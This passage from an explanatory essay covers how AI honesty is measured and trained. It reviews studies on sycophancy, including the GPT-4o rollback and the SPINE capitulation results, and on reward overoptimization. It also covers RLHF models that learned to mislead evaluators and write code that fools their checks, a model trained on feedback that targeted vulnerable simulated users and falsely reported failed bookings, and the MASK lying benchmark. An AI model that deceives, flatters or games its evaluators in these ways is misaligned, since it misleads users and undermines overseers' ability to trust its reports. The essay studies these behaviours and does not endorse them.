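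How a company offers such a change also matters. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a Massachusetts court case, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on.

A company can improve a narrow measure while the problem moves elsewhere. For example, unwanted messages could drop because strangers had started to use comments instead. Some participants therefore recommended asking users about their last session, which is broader than asking about one post but narrower than asking about their whole life. Meta also found it useful to ask how bad an experience was. In 2020, recent changes to Instagram had not made bullying less common, but users described it as less severe.

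Honesty in chatbots can be a broad or a narrow target. Measuring whether people hold truer beliefs after a year of using a chatbot would take samples like those above. A developer can check something narrower, such as whether an answer cites a source that doesn't exist, thousands of times a day.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Even a narrow, well-meant change can backfire when the recommender keeps learning from users' behavior. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a week-long campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users until each user had received one.

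In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use in the group with the boost was 14.75% higher than in the control group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of the group had received a reminder. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the boost ended. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked such videos. The campaign made it show them one, and their responses became training data. In the following weeks it showed these users more games, anime and sports and less news, music and books. The categories that gained tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change.

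Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. The researchers infer from the recommender's output what it learned. If it had learned that users like celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most, yet their share rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. Perhaps people who stay up later watch more games, and the recommender adjusted to that. Late-night use almost doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, which is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip.

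On either account, the platform had added a message about sleep without changing the recommender's objective. The recommender still used whatever people did after seeing the message to learn how to keep them watching. A team that counted only how many users saw the reminder would have called the campaign a success.

Chatbot developers could repeat this mistake if they add honest warnings to answers and keep training on users' approval. The model would then learn to give the warnings users like, and users may prefer a reassuring warning to an accurate one.

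## Training chatbots on user approval

ChatGPT's version of the item-level survey is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI made these ratings part of the reward for an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or good advice, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

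### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two explanations, describes how the company scores answers during reinforcement learning. The company combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

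Small changes can pass separate tests but fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.08 toward the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 0.12 higher with any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher with all three.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users received the new version. None of the tests used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it.

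The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of New York Times reporting, says that users in the A/B tests came back more often to a version staff called "HH", but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favorable user data more weight than the testers' judgment.

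OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. The model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It had used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mostly to track progress, but would now treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the process, planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. These changes apply to the launch decision. For training, OpenAI had promised in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to improve its techniques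 and give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, because the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Why a longer horizon may not help

People may never tire of flattery the way they eventually tire of clickbait. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

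Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. In two of the studies, according to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Saying they would return is weaker evidence than returning, but the reported success of "HH" was based on users actually returning. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Much of the harm from bad advice falls on this person, who never gets to rate it, so measuring user satisfaction over a longer period would still leave out their opinion.

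### When the reward model is wrong

Training on approval can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts raters' judgments, or because it accurately predicts judgments that are mistaken. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of the first problem, and it used models of the GPT-3 generation.

Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized language models against the smaller models' scores. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first, then peaked and fell.

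In the simplest version of the experiment, the language model writes *n* answers and the imitation picks the best. The gold score then follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) = *αd* − *βd*²,

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The coefficient *α* reflects how much optimization helps at first, and *β* how quickly the imitation becomes misleading. At small distances the first term dominates. The second grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually overtakes the first.

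With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, for a gain of 1 point. At *d* = 4 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimization. With reinforcement learning, the score rises and falls similarly but follows a different formula, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The researchers attribute the fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the imitation learned from. Well-behaved random noise in the imitation would only have slowed the gains. Larger imitations and more labels delayed the fall or made it less severe. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had about the same effect as stopping early. The researchers calculated that collecting fresh labels during training should help,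 but they did not test this.

The curve doesn't measure the second problem, because the gold model was right by definition. A reward model that imitated human raters perfectly would also imitate their mistakes.

### Mistakes that raters cannot report

A viewer can say that a video was dull, but a user who believes a false answer can't report being deceived. The resulting rating errors don't cancel out over many answers, as random errors mostly would, because they all favor falsehoods that convince people.

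If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and users notice half of its errors and approve of everything else, its approval rate is 60% + 20% = 80%. It can reach 85% by answering correctly 70% of the time, or by staying at 60% while users notice only 37.5% of its errors. Both changes earn the same reward, and on hard questions the second may be easier to learn.

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this pattern with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was used to train InstructGPT.) In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run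 it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
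| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, while the earlier one had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had a mistake that evaluators could easily find.

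When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the time limits tight, and experts with a whole afternoon would have caught more errors. But most people who press a thumbs-up button probably spend less than three minutes checking the answer.

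### Claims that depart from beliefs

These models may not have known the right answers, in which case they were persuasive but not necessarily dishonest. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, controlled what the model knew. An assistant in a simulated shop helped a user who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way.

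Training on user satisfaction raised the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, despite having information that it did not, from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information either way, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers receiving the top rating.

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by asking it the same thing in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave each option. Training changed what the model claimed much more than what it appeared to believe. This is the best evidence here that rewarding approval can damage honesty as well as accuracy, though it depends on accepting those probabilities as beliefs.

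To measure the gap, Liang and colleagues proposed a "Bullshit Index", equal to 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index rose by 0.285 after training. It would be dangerous as a training metric, however, because a model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes has *r* = −1 and an index of 0, the same as a perfectly honest model. The researchers therefore also check the sign of *r*.

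Misleading true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also became more common. The estimated harm they did to users' purchasing decisions nearly doubled, and they became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language studied. Such language is hard to label. People asked to identify the four kinds agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict, although a judge model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

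Training can also direct deception at particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy sessions, the researchers designed only 2% of users to reward the model for encouraging their harmful wishes. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage those wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

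Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change. Adding conventional safety data to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the behavior. The researchers also had a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Because a language model simulated the users, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behavior. It does show that a test of average behavior can miss harm to a small group, as can a measure of average well-being on a social network.

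Commercial rewards raise a similar concern, though the evidence is weaker. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. After training, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose by 189%, from a low base of 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harmful content increased on the other measures, but sometimes with almost no gain in popularity, so deception was not always what persuaded the simulated audiences.

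### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Language models have not become steadily less sycophantic since GPT-4o. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

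*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's automated audit of its Claude models, which scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement and apology from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports a small improvement, from an average of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, but a model that seldom flatters people unprompted may still give in when they argue.

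Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this second weakness in *SPINE*. A language model played a stubborn user who defended either a false factual premise or a stereotype (100 examples of each), with a new argument at each turn for up to 25 turns. The table gives the share of conversations in which the tested model had adopted the user's claim as its own.

| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
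|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not give the correct position even at the start. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are more relevant to everyday use, and they are high enough to matter. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own result. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 replies.

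The researchers analyzed turns in which a model gave in and its written reasoning was readable. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. If such reasoning reflects what the model believes, these are failures of honesty rather than knowledge.

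Judge models can rank responses by sycophancy more reliably than they can determine whether a response exceeds a fixed limit or identify the kind of sycophancy to correct. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two judge models scored 5,000 responses for sycophancy, and their scores correlated at 0.95. Yet for responses in the least sycophantic condition, one judge's average score was 0.046 and the other's was 0.146. If the limit for release were an average of 0.1, these responses would pass with one judge and fail with the other. When asked which of five categories a response belonged to, each judge was right less than 60% of the time.

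### Sycophancy before preference training

Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training with three sycophancy benchmarks. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

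This is good evidence that removing ratings from the reward would not be enough to eliminate sycophancy. It doesn't rule out that user approval contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because these models learned from prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, not from their own users' thumbs-up ratings. Preferences can also enter training through the example answers. OpenAI, for instance, takes some of its examples from existing models, which may have learned to please people in their own training.

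### What approval is good for

Ratings contain information about quality. OpenAI still finds thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A programmer whose code crashes knows the answer was bad, and a user who asked for a short summary knows when it is too long. Developers also rarely rely on approval alone, so a correctness signal with enough weight can override approval wherever someone can check the answer.

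Training only on complaints can also make a model less honest. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted that the tool had failed, so penalizing every thumbs-down would have taught it to hide the failure.

A developer could instead use complaints to decide which answers to check, then train the model on the judgments of people who can establish the facts. An honest report that a booking failed would then be rewarded even if the user gave it a thumbs-down. This costs more than counting user ratings because the checkers must be paid, as YouTube had to pay evaluators to find misleading videos that viewers enjoyed. The checkers would also need a random sample of answers that nobody complained about, since those would include the most convincing falsehoods.

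## Rewarding models for admitting what they do not know

User approval is a poor reward when users can't tell that an answer is wrong. There is a better theory for rewarding one part of honesty, which is admitting uncertainty. When a language model doesn't know something, developers would like it to abstain, or at least to state how likely its answer is to be right. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to score stated probabilities so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really think. The scorer can do this without knowing what the forecaster believes, as long as the right answer eventually becomes known.

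### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading is a main reason why models still make things up. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. Guessing instead of saying "I don't know" raises its score from 70 to 76 on average, but also produces an average of 24 false answers. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so under this grading a model should never abstain.

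The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead it to score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

The errors start earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts a well-calibrated model gets wrong at this stage will be at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of them wrong. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave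 a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how answers are graded. Their arithmetic is sound, but it sits awkwardly with how models are trained, because benchmark scores are not the same as training rewards. Companies use benchmarks to set goals and compare models before launch, and outsiders can't see how strongly the scores influence training. The argument is most convincing where the reward itself only marks answers right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses this kind of reward.

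### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The formula follows from one requirement. If a model has probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *c*, answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

on average. The designer wants answering and abstaining to be worth the same when *p* equals *t*. Setting *t* − (1 − *t*)*c* to zero gives *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Above the threshold it pays to answer, and below it, to abstain.

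A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, a threshold of 0.75 makes it 3, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering, so it should abstain. At *t* = 0.5, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should answer.

So a designer can use the theory to enforce a threshold, but not to choose one. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They settle for telling the model a somewhat arbitrary threshold. One model can then do best at every setting, whereas if the threshold were hidden, a cautious model and a bold one would each score badly on some tests. Some exams for people, including India's engineering entrance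 exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers under rules announced to candidates.

The researchers also want these penalties in mainstream tests, such as those for programming, because a few specialist hallucination tests can't outweigh dozens that reward guessing. They admit that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every response. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and a biography with forty claims may contain one that is made up.

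### Scoring a stated probability

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "60% sure", and score that. A scoring rule compares the stated probability *q* with the outcome *a*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rule is proper if someone who thinks the chance of a right answer is *p* can't expect a better score by reporting a number other than *p*.

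The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts, is the squared error (*q* − *a*)², so lower is better. For a true chance *p*, its average is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. If the forecaster has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 loses 0.24 points on average. Reporting 1 loses nothing 60% of the time and a full point 40% of the time, for an average loss of 0.40.

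Squaring the distance between *q* and *a* is essential. With the plain distance, reporting 0.6 would lose 0.48 on average, while claiming certainty would lose only 0.40. This would train a model to overstate its confidence, even though the rule looks just as reasonable.

Even a proper rule has a loophole here, because a model chooses the answer as well as the probability. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, attach a confidence of zero and earn a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for being right, so the reward is

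*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

If a model truthfully reports its confidence *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

The proof doesn't cover every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If the developer used it in place of the Brier score, a truthful model with a 60% chance of being right would expect about −0.07 points. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would do better by not trying to answer correctly, which isn't the case with the Brier score.

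### Training on calibration

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions. The model had to reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and state how confident it was.

The table shows accuracy and calibration error. To compute the error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

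| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

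With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed to be certain every time.

That comparison slightly overstates the new reward's advantage, because the right-or-wrong training never required the model to state its confidence. The second model is a stronger baseline, and the Brier reward did only slightly better. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, both had a calibration error of 0.10. The Brier reward is still attractive because it needs one model instead of two.

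This training lowered accuracy on similar questions by less than one percentage point. The bigger drawback was longer answers, which averaged 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 92. When the researchers told the trained model to skip its written analysis, answers shrank to 113 tokens and the calibration error rose to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of ordinary training. Another variant, for mathematics, was first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. Its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

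Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests. An error of 0.21 could mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 60% of the time. When the model answered the same question several times on these tests, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A user who learned to trust its percentages on one subject could be badly misled on another.

### Training a model to abstain

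*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to choose between answering and abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering scored better on average than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

The training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and favors the answers that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from having abstained. A three-level reward ranks abstentions above wrong answers and below right ones, so abstentions score highest only when the group contains no right answer. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it keeps getting wrong.

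In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, answered questions using retrieved documents. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. With the three-mark reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. Per hundred questions, that is about four fewer right answers and twenty fewer wrong ones. Across four sets of questions, three of which it had not trained on, the loss in accuracy was larger, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

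Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1, and an abstention *r*, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

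The model moved in the direction the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 maximizes. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the third version would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment shows that developers can control how cautious a model is, but it doesn't establish how cautious the model should be.

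Cruder methods can make a model too cautious to be useful. For comparison, the researchers had a model try each training question 256 times, relabeled the ones it never got right with "I don't know", and trained it to imitate the labels. On a test of school mathematics, that model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model solved 83.0% without any of this training, and the version with three marks solved 84.6%.

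The same labels also failed to improve the three-mark reward. Results got slightly worse when Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on questions the model had originally never answered correctly. They suggest that the labels were out of date, since what a model can answer changes as it trains. Any honesty label that developers collect once and reuse throughout training could become outdated for the same reason.

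Caution did not transfer perfectly either. On the hardest set of questions, without documents, Llama answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. If it had followed a 50% threshold accurately, at least half of the answers it gave would have been right.

### How often current models guess

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use for their largest models, but outsiders can test how those models behave. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer without a search engine and are told to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

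The benchmark produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The index is the share right minus the share wrong, times 100. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39%, among the highest, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly but came first, with an index of 4.8, because it guessed less.

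Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those rates, if each model failed to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, Gemini would give 352 false answers and Claude 192.

Training choices probably explain this. Differences in knowledge can't easily do so, because the rate leaves out everything a model got right. Gemini 3 Pro's successor had a rate of about 50%, 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose modestly, so a model can evidently guess less without knowing less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* was written by four researchers, three of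 whom worked at OpenAI, so the company's later guessing rates are unlikely to reflect ignorance of the problem.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining guessing is deliberate. Some models may guess because they misjudge what they know, and others because their developers think users prefer an attempt. The second reason is sometimes a good one. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched the test that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, where the user can run the code, but that models shouldn't make up facts.

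A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model. The lowest rate on the firm's September 2026 leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably seldom answers. The index, by contrast, can favor a knowledgeable model that seldom abstains. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it must have got about 24% of the questions wrong, or roughly seven in ten of those it failed to get right. It still came within a point of first place because it knew so much and each error subtracted only one point. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have scored about −5. The model might have answered differently if the instructions had stated that penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but they state only that an error is worse than abstaining.

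Companies also publish their own rates, which can differ greatly from these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell too, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51%. The two figures needn't conflict, since Artificial Analysis chooses difficult questions and calculates its rate only over those a model fails to answer correctly. But a company that promised to "halve hallucinations" could choose the measure that was easier to reduce.

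### When a calibrated model lies

All of these scores depend on what a model reports when a falsehood can only lower its mark. A model can report its confidence accurately on a test and still mislead a customer. In the simulated shop studied by Liang and colleagues, training on user satisfaction changed the assistant's sales claims far more than the probabilities it gave in multiple-choice form. A calibration test based on the multiple-choice answers would have shown little wrong.

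*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states without it. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false. It might cast the model as a press officer whose employer needs the rate to look low. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the question neutrally three times, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions.

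A judge model then reads every reply and records which value of the proposition the reply asserts, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory statement under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model avoids the issue under pressure, the example doesn't count as a lie. Comparing beliefs with the facts gives a separate accuracy score.

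Among the models tested, Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0% of the examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate among the leading models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy and honesty evidently differ in practice as well as in definition. Telling two older Llama models to be honest raised their honesty scores by only 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models lie.

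Two checks support the method. Human labels agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of 150 cases. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is accurate enough to compare models that differ by twenty points, but with errors in about one case in seven, a model trained on these verdicts through reinforcement learning would have many mistakes to exploit.

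Ren and colleagues treat a consistent answer to a neutral question as a belief, a working definition they acknowledge is disputed. Larger models meet it more often, which complicates the result on size. An example without a consistent belief can't count as a lie, so a larger model has more chances to be counted as lying, which may account for some of the negative correlation. Computing the rate only over examples with a consistent belief would avoid this problem, and the researchers do so in another experiment.

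Some of the examples are a poor fit for the definition of lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt. In one kind, the prompt gives the model the facts privately and encourages a false account of them, so the researchers don't elicit a belief. In another, the user asks outright for disinformation. A model that complies may help the user deceive others, but it isn't deceiving the user, and a developer might prefer to treat this as misuse. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not test for it in the replies.

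The benchmark also doesn't measure deception by omission or by true but misleading statements. A model can pass by changing the subject, because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. No leading model gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time, so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at least a quarter of the examples must have ended in evasion or without a clear belief. Training on this score would encourage evasion, much as a generous reward for abstaining encourages models not to answer.

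The benchmark compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Training could therefore raise the score in a worse way, by teaching a model that gave a convenient falsehood under pressure to give it in reply to the neutral questions too. The benchmark would then classify the model as honest but mistaken. This is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues feared. The separate accuracy score would reveal it, but only on questions where the developer already knows the truth, and on those the developer could have rewarded true statements in the first place.

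## Using lie detectors to label training data

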